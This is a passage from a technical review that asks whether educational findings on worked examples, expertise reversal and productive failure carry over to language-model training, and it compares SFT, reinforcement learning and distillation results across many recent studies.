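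### Prediction without a shared mechanism

The five predictions could still be right even if the reasoning that suggested them is wrong, but how much to trust them before anyone tests them depends on the strength of the analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes a very strong analogy, in which engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. A weak analogy shows only that an idea is worth investigating. The entry notes that Darwin regarded the likeness between breeding animals and natural selection this way. He thought it made natural selection "in some very slight degree" probable, and he then tested the hypothesis against a large number of facts.

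The comparison between students and models belongs near the weak end because no known equation governs both, but it does have some structure. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations between different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. In both fields, a beginner who fails without help has little to learn from, and a solution supplies what is missing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Mary Hesse also required that causal relations connect the elements on each side of a fruitful scientific analogy. Here the causes differ, because searching for a solution uses up a student's working memory, while failing deprives a model of a reward. The shared relation can therefore suggest that help is useful at low pass rates, but not that it does harm at high ones, where the explanation for students again depends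 on working memory.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes from education the idea of support that fits the learner and ends as the learner improves. A teacher model regularly reads the student model's attempts and adds strategies or hints to the student's training prompts. The student has to do without them in the final test. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the student succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. With a fixed set of published strategies instead, the student scored 8.1 points below that same baseline. The fixed strategies also differed in content from the teacher's, so the gap between fixed and adaptive support does not measure the value of adaptation alone.

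GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so it provides no learning signal when all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that support must therefore change during training, since too little help leads to the first case and too much leads to the second. Education suggested the design, but this property of GRPO explains much of why it might work.

So a success for one prediction gives little reason to believe the others, because the causes may have nothing in common. For the same reason, the predictions are most valuable where machine learning's own arguments do not already imply them. Anyone who knows that a model gets little signal from attempts that almost always fail would expect demonstrations to help at a pass rate of 0.001. That argument gives much less reason to expect a failed attempt to make a later demonstration more effective, so a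 clear result there would be better evidence of whether comparing models to students is useful.

### What a fair test has to hold equal

With students, the natural thing to hold equal is study time, as Sweller and Cooper did in their fifth experiment. Model training has no single equivalent. Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems, each with a demonstration of 500 tokens, and RLVR makes eight attempts of the same length at each problem. One pass of SFT trains on 500,000 tokens. One pass of RLVR trains on 4 million, and the model has to write them first. Holding one quantity equal leaves others different:

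| Held equal | Question the test answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Which method gets more out of the same problems? | RLVR may use many times more text and computation |
| Training tokens | Which method teaches more per token? | SFT may cover more problems or repeat them more often |
| Computation | Which method is the better use of hardware? | The number of problems and updates; the cost of writing the demonstrations, unless the test counts it |
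| Elapsed time | Which method finishes sooner? | The number of processors and how well each method uses them |

All four questions are reasonable, but they can have different answers. Computation is probably closest to study time because it includes the effort of making the attempts. A test of whether demonstrations contain better information should instead start from the same problems and report the computation alongside the scores.

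Even SFT runs with the same number of updates can produce very different results. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained versions of Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, with one demonstration per update. One version made a single pass through 51,200 demonstrations and averaged 17 per cent on three tests of mathematics and science. Another made 32 passes through only 1,600 demonstrations and averaged 39 per cent. Part of the reason is that the first version finished its answer in only 24 per cent of attempts, compared with about 89 per cent for models trained for 32 passes. A model trained by RLVR that scored 30 per cent would therefore beat the first version but lose to the second.

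Software errors can have a similar effect. Several papers had reported that mixed methods, which combine demonstrations and own attempts in a single stage, did better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to faults in the SFT runs used for comparison. To save memory, training programs split each batch of demonstrations into pieces, compute the changes to the model from each piece, and add them up. Under some settings, a widely used program used only the changes from the first piece.

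A second error gave each piece equal weight, whatever its length. If a piece of 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 and one of 900 tokens has an average loss of 0.5, the correct average is 0.55, but the faulty program calculated 0.75. Fixing both errors raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. In another paper, the SFT run had neither error but used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times lower than the others. With better settings, the apparent gain from the mixed method shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

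Limozin and colleagues then ran the comparison again with the same starting model and the same 46,000 problems and demonstrations. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with a reported 53.2 for the best mixed method. A shortened version scored 55.6 with about half the computation of one mixed method and less than half that of another. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method kept a small lead. They repeated their own runs three times but reproduced the two mixed methods only once, because of the cost.

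Most comparisons in machine learning are poor tests of the five predictions because they are designed to show that a new method beats an older one. The methods usually differ in several ways at once, and researchers may tune the new one more carefully. They also often report one average for a whole benchmark, which can hide a reversal. If learning from demonstrations scores ten points higher on hard problems and ten points lower on an equal number of easy ones, the two methods have the same average.

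A fair test of expertise reversal would measure pass rates and set the boundary between low and high before training, so that nobody could decide afterwards which problems counted as hard. It would train copies of one model on each group of problems, tune both methods with equal care, and repeat every run. It would then test each copy without help on new problems and on some older tasks, so that forgetting would not be mistaken for expertise reversal.

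## Do demonstrations stop helping once a model can already solve the task?

As a model's pass rate on a task rises, demonstrations could help less, make no difference, or make the model worse. Only the last would be a true expertise reversal. RLVR gets more signal as a model improves, so it can overtake SFT even while demonstrations still help. The wiring-diagram experiment did find harm, since trained people did worse when the same diagrams contained written explanations. The closest test for a model is to add demonstrations to its training, change nothing else, and check whether the final score falls.

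### Models of different strength

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the methods on four vision-language models, which take images as well as text. All four are open Qwen models, and the number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The training questions came from 13 existing datasets on subjects such as geometry, charts and school science. SFT used about 50,000 demonstrations written by two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and reinforcement learning used about 30,000 questions from the same source. The scores below are average percentages on four tests of mathematics with pictures.

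| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 55.9 |

SFT beat GRPO by roughly 2 points on the three weaker models and lost by 0.6 on the strongest. Its lead over DAPO fell from 2.0 points on the weakest model to 0.7, −0.1 and −2.4 as the models got stronger. This matches the direction of the predicted reversal. But demonstrations still helped the strongest model, as SFT raised its score by 4.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the weakest.

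The strongest model did get worse at more ordinary visual questions. Its average on five tests of them fell from 69.3 to 67.4 after SFT. The drop was slightly larger after GRPO (to 67.1) and larger still after DAPO (to 65.8), so the decline was not specific to learning from demonstrations.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model gets little signal from its own attempts because most of them fail. This explanation doesn't rely on the idea that guidance becomes a burden.

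Whether reinforcement learning beats SFT also depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, SFT beat GRPO on every model, including the strongest, and SFT on 2,000 demonstrations performed about as well as GRPO on 20,000 questions. With 10,000 to 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or declined slightly. A developer with few training problems might therefore prefer demonstrations even for a capable model.

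Another difficulty is that the stronger students had less to gain from their teachers. The 7B model that wrote some of the demonstrations was also the strongest student, so it was trained partly on its own work, while the 2B model learned from demonstrations much better than its own. DeepSeek's early 2025 report on its R1 model suggests that the gap between teacher and student matters. In that report, distillation from the much stronger R1 beat direct reinforcement learning on a 32B model, which is far larger than any in the table.

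*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that SFT suits small models, but its own results suggest the opposite. Three text-only Qwen models were trained on problems with solutions by R1. The weakest, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 15.5 per cent before training, 32.6 after SFT and 34.2 after reinforcement learning. The two 7B models started at 27.1 and 31.4 per cent, and scored 0.9 and 2.1 points higher with SFT than with reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a very small student cannot make much use of R1's long solutions. The student's strength alone therefore does not determine which method works better.

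### SFT as a start for reinforcement learning

A better test of harm is to compare reinforcement learning after SFT, the order developers usually use, with the same reinforcement learning alone. In the vision-language experiments, starting with SFT added 3.3, 4.5 and 3.4 points to GRPO on the three weaker models and 1.0 on the strongest. With DAPO, the gains were 7.0, 3.6, 1.6 and −0.1 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. A later survey, also led by Yu, describes this as evidence that SFT can harm strong models, but the demonstrations had only stopped making a difference, since a loss of 0.1 points is too small to count as harm.

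Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, did find that demonstrations lowered performance. They also used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest model in the table above, and trained it on 34,000 questions with pictures. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average on five benchmarks from 50.3 to 55.1 per cent. When SFT came first, the final score was only 51.4, the same as after SFT alone and 3.7 points lower than after reinforcement learning alone. Cutting SFT to a single pass through the data did not solve the problem.

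The same model gained a point from starting with SFT in one laboratory and lost almost four in another. Its prior knowledge was the same in both, so that cannot explain the difference. The two groups used different training settings and only some of the same tests, but their demonstrations also differed greatly. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a model that had learned R1's long, self-questioning style of reasoning, and after SFT the student's answers were more than ten times as long as before. Yu and colleagues also tried that dataset and found that it hurt performance on general visual tests more than text written by Qwen models did.

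In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 text-only problems with solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its average score fell to 48.7. When they used R1's solutions to the same problems instead, it rose to 52.5. Only the solutions differed, so whether the demonstrations helped or hurt depended on which model wrote them.

Other studies in the survey by Yu and colleagues suggest that developers can also do too much SFT. Models from an early stage of SFT are often better starting points for reinforcement learning, and a higher score after SFT does not guarantee a higher score after reinforcement learning. For text-only mathematics, however, the survey's conclusion matches Limozin and colleagues' repaired comparison, in which plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning performed best.

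### Teachers weaker than their students

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. The researchers started with five text-only Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, that had already learned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems turned a copy of each model into an expert. The researchers then used these experts to teach the original models and measured accuracy on 6,300 new problems.

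In one comparison, the expert with 0.5 billion weights taught much larger students. Some students received only on-policy distillation. Others first had one epoch (one complete pass) of SFT on the expert's solutions to 20,000 problems, followed by the same distillation. The table gives the highest accuracy each student reached. The middle column is calculated from the reported losses.

| Student | On-policy distillation only | SFT on the teacher's text first | Loss |
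|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 54.8% | 6.6 |
| 7B | 72.7% | 57.0% | 15.7 |
| 14B | 77.7% | 58.3% | 19.4 |

The teacher solved only 39.8 per cent of the test problems, and the SFT epoch lowered every student to about that level. The 14B model, the most capable student, therefore lost the most, 32 points, and later training recovered only part of that loss. This looks like expertise reversal, but the teacher's low accuracy may explain it.

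The experts in Kalyuga's experiments received redundant guidance, which is correct information the learner already has. The 14B model instead received poor guidance, which was worse than what it would have produced alone. The better the student was, the more it could lose by copying that guidance, just as an accomplished pianist would get worse by practising a beginner's mistakes. This kind of harm can be explained without cognitive load theory.

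Across Bao and colleagues' pairings of teacher and student, the harm from demonstrations varied with the quality of the teacher rather than the knowledge of the student. When the teacher was an expert of the student's own size, training on its solutions alone came within one point of on-policy distillation. The 14B student started at around 70 per cent and reached 87.3 per cent with on-policy distillation from its best teacher, so good demonstrations probably added more than ten points to a model that could already solve most of the problems. But with the weak teacher, training on demonstrations alone fell 28.4 points short of on-policy distillation.

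Copying a weaker model can do harm even when the student writes every attempt itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B student that scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Its teacher, a 1.5B model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 51.3 per cent. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50 per cent.

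Feng and colleagues then separated what the teacher had learned from what it was. They compared the teacher with its own earlier version and gave each token the score

score = log(teacher's probability after reinforcement learning) − log(its probability before)

Suppose training has reduced a weak teacher's probability of writing the wrong "3" after "2x +" from 0.6 to 0.3, while a strong student's probability is 0.01. If the student makes this mistake, ordinary on-policy distillation gives it a score of log 0.3 − log 0.01, or about +3.4, which rewards the mistake. The new score compares the teacher after training with the teacher before it, giving log 0.3 − log 0.6, or about −0.7, which discourages the mistake. Training with such scores raised the same student from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent. The weak teacher had information that was useful to a stronger student, but its finished solutions were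 a poor way to convey it.

In Bao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary on-policy distillation from a weak teacher did improve stronger students. However, they report the best scores reached during training, and the students' scores fell afterwards, most clearly with the smallest teacher. This may explain some of the disagreement.

### Problem by problem

Chen and colleagues sorted their benchmark questions into five difficulty levels by how often the untrained model answered them correctly in 16 attempts. SFT lowered accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly at least 12 times. It raised accuracy on harder questions, and on the hardest it did so by more than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy at every level.

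Ma and colleagues found much the same in text-only mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems, with either reinforcement learning or SFT, and tested them on 1,000 others. Reinforcement learning worked better on problems the original model had solved in at least three of eight attempts, while SFT worked better on those it had never solved. After SFT, the model also failed some problems it used to get right.

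SFT probably does reduce accuracy on easy questions, though part of this pattern is statistical. A model that always answers a question correctly can only get worse at it. A high score over eight or 16 attempts is also partly luck, so some decline would appear on a second test even without training. But the same was true for the models trained by reinforcement learning, and their accuracy on easy questions did not fall.

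Ma and colleagues studied which problems should come with demonstrations, which sorting the test questions does not show. Their method, ReLIFT, trains mainly by reinforcement learning. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, it saves a correct solution by R1, and once it has saved enough of these, it runs one step of SFT on them. A comparison version ran SFT just as often, but on problems the model had solved at least once.

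| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 46.9% |
| With demonstrations for problems it never solved | 52.6% |
| With demonstrations for other problems | 45.5% |

This comes closer to a true reversal than anything in the comparisons between models. The teacher was much stronger than the student and its solutions were correct, yet the student scored 1.4 points lower with demonstrations on problems it could already solve than with no demonstrations. A gap that small could disappear in another run, but the 7.1-point difference between the two sets of demonstrations is much harder to dismiss.

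The boundary is not sharp, however. In shorter runs on five of the tests, Ma and colleagues also included problems that the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When the program collected more solutions before each SFT step, the best of these runs scored 49.1 and 49.3 per cent, against 49.0 with never-solved problems only. Frequent SFT steps did much more damage than easy problems. When the program ran one after every step of reinforcement learning, the model's average on the six tests fell to 23.8 per cent, below the 31.4 it had before any training. SFT on its own gave 49.0, so the drop came from interference between the two methods.

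Developers have begun to divide up problems this way. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 31B to turn plain English questions into database queries. They sampled 16 attempts from the model at each training question. If none was correct, they showed the model the reference query and asked it to write out reasoning that led to it, keeping the result only if the final query worked. For questions the model could already solve, they used its own correct attempts, so that SFT would not change how it handled those questions.

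| Training | Accuracy with one attempt | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| SFT | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 81.9% |

Demonstrations mainly increased the number of questions the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), while reinforcement learning made it more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes. The final advantage of 0.7 points from the SFT start amounts to about ten of the 1,534 test questions. It deserves some caution because Kakkar and colleagues report the untrained model's accuracy as 71.2 per cent in one table and 71.7 in another. The pass@16 gain of more than four points is more robust. Neither result shows that dividing the problems was necessary, because that would require a comparison with a model that received the reference-based solutions for every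 question.

### Examples in the prompt

Developers can also put worked examples in a model's prompt without changing its weights. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, tested this on eight Llama models from 2023 and 2024. With and without examples, each model answered school mathematics problems and judged whether short texts were for, against or neutral towards a topic. A standard program chose examples that resembled the question.

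The examples corrected some wrong answers but also made some right ones wrong. In the worst cases, the model lost correct answers on 14 per cent of all the mathematics problems and 18 per cent of the texts. Llama-3-70B, the largest model without instruction training, lost more correct answers than it gained. Two of the older and weaker chat models were also especially prone to losing correct answers, so the harm did not increase consistently with ability. Some answers would probably have changed after any alteration to the prompt, even one that offered no help.

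Cui and Sachan also estimated how the benefit of examples varied with the difficulty of the question for each model. When models judged texts, examples helped more on harder questions, as the reversal prediction implies. In mathematics, they helped more on easier questions, although for some models the relationship was very weak. The mathematics result does not fit the prediction, which should work at least as well there because so many worked-example studies have been about mathematics.

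Cui and Sachan then gave examples only for questions that a statistical model predicted the Llama model would fail alone but solve with help. In mathematics, six of the eight models did at least as well this way as they did with examples for every question, and the prompts were shorter. Cui and Sachan appear to have chosen the cut-off points that worked best on the same questions, so a developer who had to choose them in advance might gain less. Still, the result supports the advice not to give a model examples for questions it can already solve, whatever the reason examples make its answers worse.

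In a different experiment with help in the prompt, reported in *SLATE*, teaching slides lowered the score of the smallest of four vision-language models by 1.4 points and raised the others by 4.0 to 5.0. *SLATE* describes this as expertise reversal, but an expertise reversal would have harmed the most capable model. The smallest model was more like the students in Seufert's study who knew too little to use the help.

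### Why demonstrations harm a capable model

According to Kalyuga, redundant guidance harms knowledgeable students because they cannot avoid checking it against what they know. In SFT, a redundant demonstration should have almost no effect on a model, because the gradient on each demonstrated token's logit has a size of one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives every token in a solution a probability of 0.99, each of these gradients is only 0.01.

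A model can usually solve a problem in more than one way. It might expand the bracket in 60 per cent of its solutions and divide first in the other 40 per cent. If the demonstrations have the same proportions and wording, training on them pushes the model towards each method, but the pushes cancel out on average. Keeping only correct solutions leaves a push towards correctness, which shrinks to nothing as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent. So a demonstration can do harm only if it differs from what the model would have written. This is not true of students, because guidance that repeats what they already know can hinder them.

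The departure can be stylistic. Chen and colleagues found that SFT had changed their model's probabilities most at the beginnings of sentences, where the model chooses words such as "first", "alternative" or "wait". On one benchmark, the model wrote "wait" 249,091 times after SFT, while neither the original model nor the one trained by reinforcement learning wrote it at all. Many of the easy questions only required reading something off a picture, and long deliberation gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. This looks rather like the way unnecessary explanations hinder an expert, except that the expert is hindered while studying and the model is hindered later, when it answers. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites a related finding that the best length for a model's written reasoning increases with the task's difficulty and decreases with the model's ability.

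Training on demonstrations can overwrite a skill the model already has, as it did when the 14B model fell to the level of its tiny teacher. Reinforcement learning can do the same. Chen and colleagues ran it with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, and removing the easiest questions from the training set lowered the final average from 55.1 to 52.8 per cent. The model had solved those questions on every attempt, so they provided no reward signal, but the penalty had kept its behaviour on them stable. Existing skills may therefore need protection under either method.

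The experiments on individual problems offer little support for a third possibility, that demonstrations make a model's attempts too similar, leaving later reinforcement learning with fewer useful comparisons. SFT raised pass@16 in ReToolSQL, and in ReLIFT the model's choice of tokens stayed more varied with the added demonstrations than with reinforcement learning alone. Lost variety might still matter when the demonstrations all follow one narrow method.

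These explanations differ from the students' explanation on what happens when a capable model trains on correct solutions, in its own style, to problems it already solves. If redundancy itself were harmful, the model should get worse, whereas the mathematics of SFT predicts almost no change. Kakkar and colleagues included such solutions for their easier questions but mixed them with the reference-based solutions to the hard ones, so the model's improvement after SFT doesn't show the effect of either kind alone.

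## Does failing first help a model learn from the solution?

The literal equivalent of productive failure for a model is eight failed attempts under GRPO, followed by SFT on a correct solution to the same problem. If gᵢ is the direction in which attempt i could push the weights, eight rewards of 0 give

Aᵢ = 0 − (0 + … + 0) / 8 = 0

change in weights ∝ 0 × g₁ + … + 0 × g₈ = 0

Other problems in the batch may change the model before SFT begins, but the failures contribute nothing.

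In some training programs, groups in which every attempt fails do have an effect, though an unwanted one. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, divide each attempt's relative reward by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of its group. Suppose two groups are evenly split between right and wrong answers and six fail completely. The relative rewards in those six groups are all zero, and including them halves the standard deviation, which doubles the updates from the other two. Lee and colleagues got clearly worse results when they included the zeros.

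### Attempts before demonstrations

A developer could still reverse the usual order and run a whole stage of RLVR before SFT. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both orders on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using R1's solutions as demonstrations. The table gives averages across five mathematics tests, calculated from the individual test scores.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
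| SFT | 47.3% |
| RLVR | 49.4% |
| SFT, then RLVR | 52.5% |
| RLVR, then SFT | 37.4% |
| RLVR, then SFT with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities | 38.3% |

SFT raised the untrained model's score by 13 points but lowered the RLVR-trained model's score by 12. The penalty recovered less than one point of that loss.

Fu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. After RLVR, entropy was very low, so the model nearly always made the same choices. Entropy rose sharply as accuracy fell at the start of SFT, then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. In the untrained model, entropy rose only briefly during SFT, then declined steadily as accuracy improved. Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR reduces a model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from further training.

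The SFT settings may also partly explain the poor result for the reverse order. Limozin and colleagues found that this paper's learning rate for SFT was too low. If the reverse order used the same rate, SFT may have disrupted the model's own way of solving problems without training it enough to replace that with R1's. Limozin and colleagues repeated only the usual order, so the evidence for the poor result still comes from one model in one laboratory.

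The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of failing first, because the RLVR stage rewarded the model's successes. Unlike Kapur's students, who had not found a working method before their lesson, the model began SFT more certain of methods that had worked.

There is good reason to start with demonstrations when a model knows little about a subject. Limozin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining included little mathematical reasoning. After SFT, the model received rewards on about 60 per cent of its attempts at the start of RLVR. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 33.9 per cent after SFT to 43.7 per cent after RLVR. Two methods that mixed demonstrations with the model's own attempts from the start received almost no rewards at first, and the best reported score for any mixed method was 21.5 per cent.

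However, the SFT stage can go on too long. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) followed two models as they learned a card game. Their performance on unfamiliar versions of the game peaked early in SFT and then declined. Reinforcement learning could restore much of the lost ability, unless SFT had gone on too long.

Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, trains on demonstrations and the model's own attempts in the same batch instead of one after the other, and uses entropy to decide how much weight each gets. In Limozin and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, it was the best of the mixed methods but scored below SFT followed by RLVR.

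### Failure as a guide to which solutions to show

ReLIFT, Ma and colleagues' method of interrupting RLVR with steps of SFT on R1's solutions, also gives the model demonstrations after it has made attempts, but only for problems where every attempt failed. As the model improves, it has fewer of these problems, so SFT becomes less frequent.

Demonstrations for these problems worked much better than demonstrations for problems the model could sometimes solve. Timing also mattered. With the same number of demonstrations but an SFT step after every eighth RLVR step, the score was 49.1 per cent instead of 52.6.

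The arithmetic at the start of this section rules out the idea that failing prepared the model for the solutions. Ma and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which could have changed the weights after a failure. They did not include a control copy of the model that gets the same demonstrations at the same moments but skips the failed attempts. Apart from random variation, that copy should end up identical. The failures show which problems to demonstrate, much as a pretest shows a teacher which topics to cover, and another way of finding the same problems would work just as well.

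Choosing demonstrations this way let ReLIFT use only 8,640 of the 46,000 available, but it is unclear whether this produces a better model. When Limozin and colleagues ran ReLIFT themselves, it averaged 48.8 per cent on six mathematics tests, while SFT on all 46,000 demonstrations averaged 52.2 per cent.

Failures can also guide the choice of new practice problems. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system called Forge that groups failures by cause. In one case, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but missed one. In another, it accepted only two of ten payment requests. Both times it had read only the first page of results. Forge records this as a single weakness and writes new tasks that target it, including some in which the obvious correction would be wrong. The added tasks improved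 GRPO's results by 4 to 8 points in three comparisons with equal training budgets. This benefit doesn't require the model to have learned anything from failing.

### Explanations written around a mistake

A teacher model can use a wrong answer more directly by explaining what went wrong. Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, did this on a very large scale:

1. A teacher model with 32 billion weights reads a passage from the web and writes a multiple-choice question with four options.
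2. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answers it.
3. Another model identifies which option the small model chose.
4. If the choice is wrong or unclear, the teacher reads the whole answer, diagnoses the likely misconception and writes a correct explanation.
5. If the choice is right, the teacher explains why that option is correct and why each of the others is wrong.

The resulting texts total 191 billion tokens. Vitabile and colleagues trained separate models on the two kinds of explanation, and another on Cosmopedia-v2, an existing collection of AI-written educational text.

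| Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU science subjects | Clear answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia-v2 | 20.6% | 21.0% | 20.4% | 72.7% |
| Explanations of wrong answers | 29.8% | 23.1% | 23.3% | 78.1% |
| Explanations after right answers | 47.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 99.5% |

Training on explanations of mistakes worked better than training on Cosmopedia-v2, but training on explanations that followed right answers worked much better still, with higher scores in 18 of the 19 MMLU subjects. Part of this gap comes from how clearly the models answered. Unclear answers counted as wrong, so some scores fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Among clear answers on MMLU, both models were right about 30 per cent of the time.

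The comparison is also uneven because the mistakes came from harder questions, the explanations of those mistakes contained about a quarter fewer tokens, and the teacher discussed every option only after right answers. Testing whether the diagnosis helps would require the teacher to explain the same questions in the same format, once with the wrong answer in view and once without it.

Even that would not test whether failing first helps, because the models in the table had not failed at anything beforehand. Vitabile and colleagues started them from random weights, and the mistakes came from a different, already pretrained model.

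Lee and colleagues trained the same model that had made the mistakes. The students were small Qwen3.5 models that take images as well as text, and the teacher was a 27B model. One method trained the student on teacher solutions that took its errors into account, and the other used only the teacher's correct solutions. For students with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, the first method led to scores 0.6 to 2.0 points higher on average across text, image and video tests. This is modest evidence that models learn more from a solution that addresses their mistakes, although the two methods may have differed in other ways. Both methods also left the students worse at the text and video tests than before training.

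### Feedback on the model's own attempt

A model can also act as its own teacher if it gets information about its failure. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO:

1. The model writes an attempt.
2. A program checks it and returns a message, such as an error or the result of a failed test.
3. The same model reads the question again with this message. If another of its attempts succeeded, it sees that solution instead.
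4. The program calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of the original attempt.
5. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards these better-informed ones.

The program scores each token as in on-policy distillation, with the better-informed model as the teacher. For 2(x + 3) = 14, the message might be that x = 5.5 gives 17 instead of 14. If the message lowers the model's probability of writing the mistaken "3" from 0.7 to 0.2, the score is about −1.25. The model can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt failed, and the correction applies mainly to the mistake.

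Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from recent contests. Their method raised its accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The final test used the same problems with a fuller set of checks, so these scores do not measure how well the model handles new problems.

They then varied what the model saw when it reconsidered an attempt, with a slightly shorter period of training:

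| Information in the prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Output of the failed attempt | 39.9% |
| A correct solution of its own, if it had one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt itself | 44.5% |

In the standard prompt, the output appears only if no attempt at the problem succeeded. The 5.7-point difference between the second and third rows therefore probably comes largely from problems where the model would otherwise have had nothing to learn from. This is a benefit of feedback on failure, but it requires a program to explain what happened.

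Showing the model its failed attempt again made things worse, and the model tended to repeat the approach that had failed. Before any training, its new program produced the same output as the old one 30 per cent of the time when it saw the old attempt, compared with 10 per cent when it saw only the other information. In a productive-failure lesson, a teacher discusses students' solutions to show why they don't work, but a prompt that only adds the failed attempt doesn't include that explanation.

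The model can also write a new answer after the feedback and then be trained to give that answer on the first try. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops this approach with written critiques. The SDPO experiments tested a simple version that used SFT on the successful new answers. It scored 42.7 per cent, only slightly more than GRPO, and had to generate twice as many answers as SDPO.

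The results also depend on how well the model can interpret its mistakes. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the model, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that performance could get worse when the model made only one attempt at each question. Raw feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure, so in that paper, the model first works out the cause.

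This kind of self-teaching has also had limited success with agents. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains, and *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) examines a case where it did not help at all.

These methods test whether a model can learn from its failures, but none of them then gives it an expert's solution, so they don't test whether failing first makes a later demonstration more useful. With SDPO, for example, learning from failed attempts helped the model solve very hard programming problems in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

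### A wrong attempt beside the correct solution

The main method that Lee and colleagues propose, ZPPO, comes closer to a productive-failure lesson because the model sees both its own failure and a correct solution:

1. The student attempts a question several times. If fewer than half the attempts are correct, the question counts as hard.
2. The program picks one wrong attempt and one correct solution by the teacher. The teacher shortens both.
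3. The student sees the two in random order, without being told which is correct, and attempts the question again.
4. RLVR trains the student on these new attempts and on its ordinary ones.
5. The question can come back later, until the student gets it right at least half the time without help.

A second kind of prompt lists only the student's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them. With both kinds of prompt, the 2B student eventually mastered 28 per cent of the repeated questions it had never solved when they were first classed as hard, compared with 4 per cent with repetition alone.

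Lee and colleagues also varied what the student saw alongside the question. The table shows the 2B student's average scores on three groups of tests and omits the prompts that list only wrong answers. The last column shows the share of the student's attempts that another model judged to be copied.

| Shown with hard questions | Text | Images | Video | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 | n/a |
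| Correct solution only | 46.3 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 87% |
| Correct and wrong, anonymous | 49.1 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 14% |
| Correct and wrong, not anonymous | 46.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 79% |
| Unrelated solutions | 46.9 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 3% |

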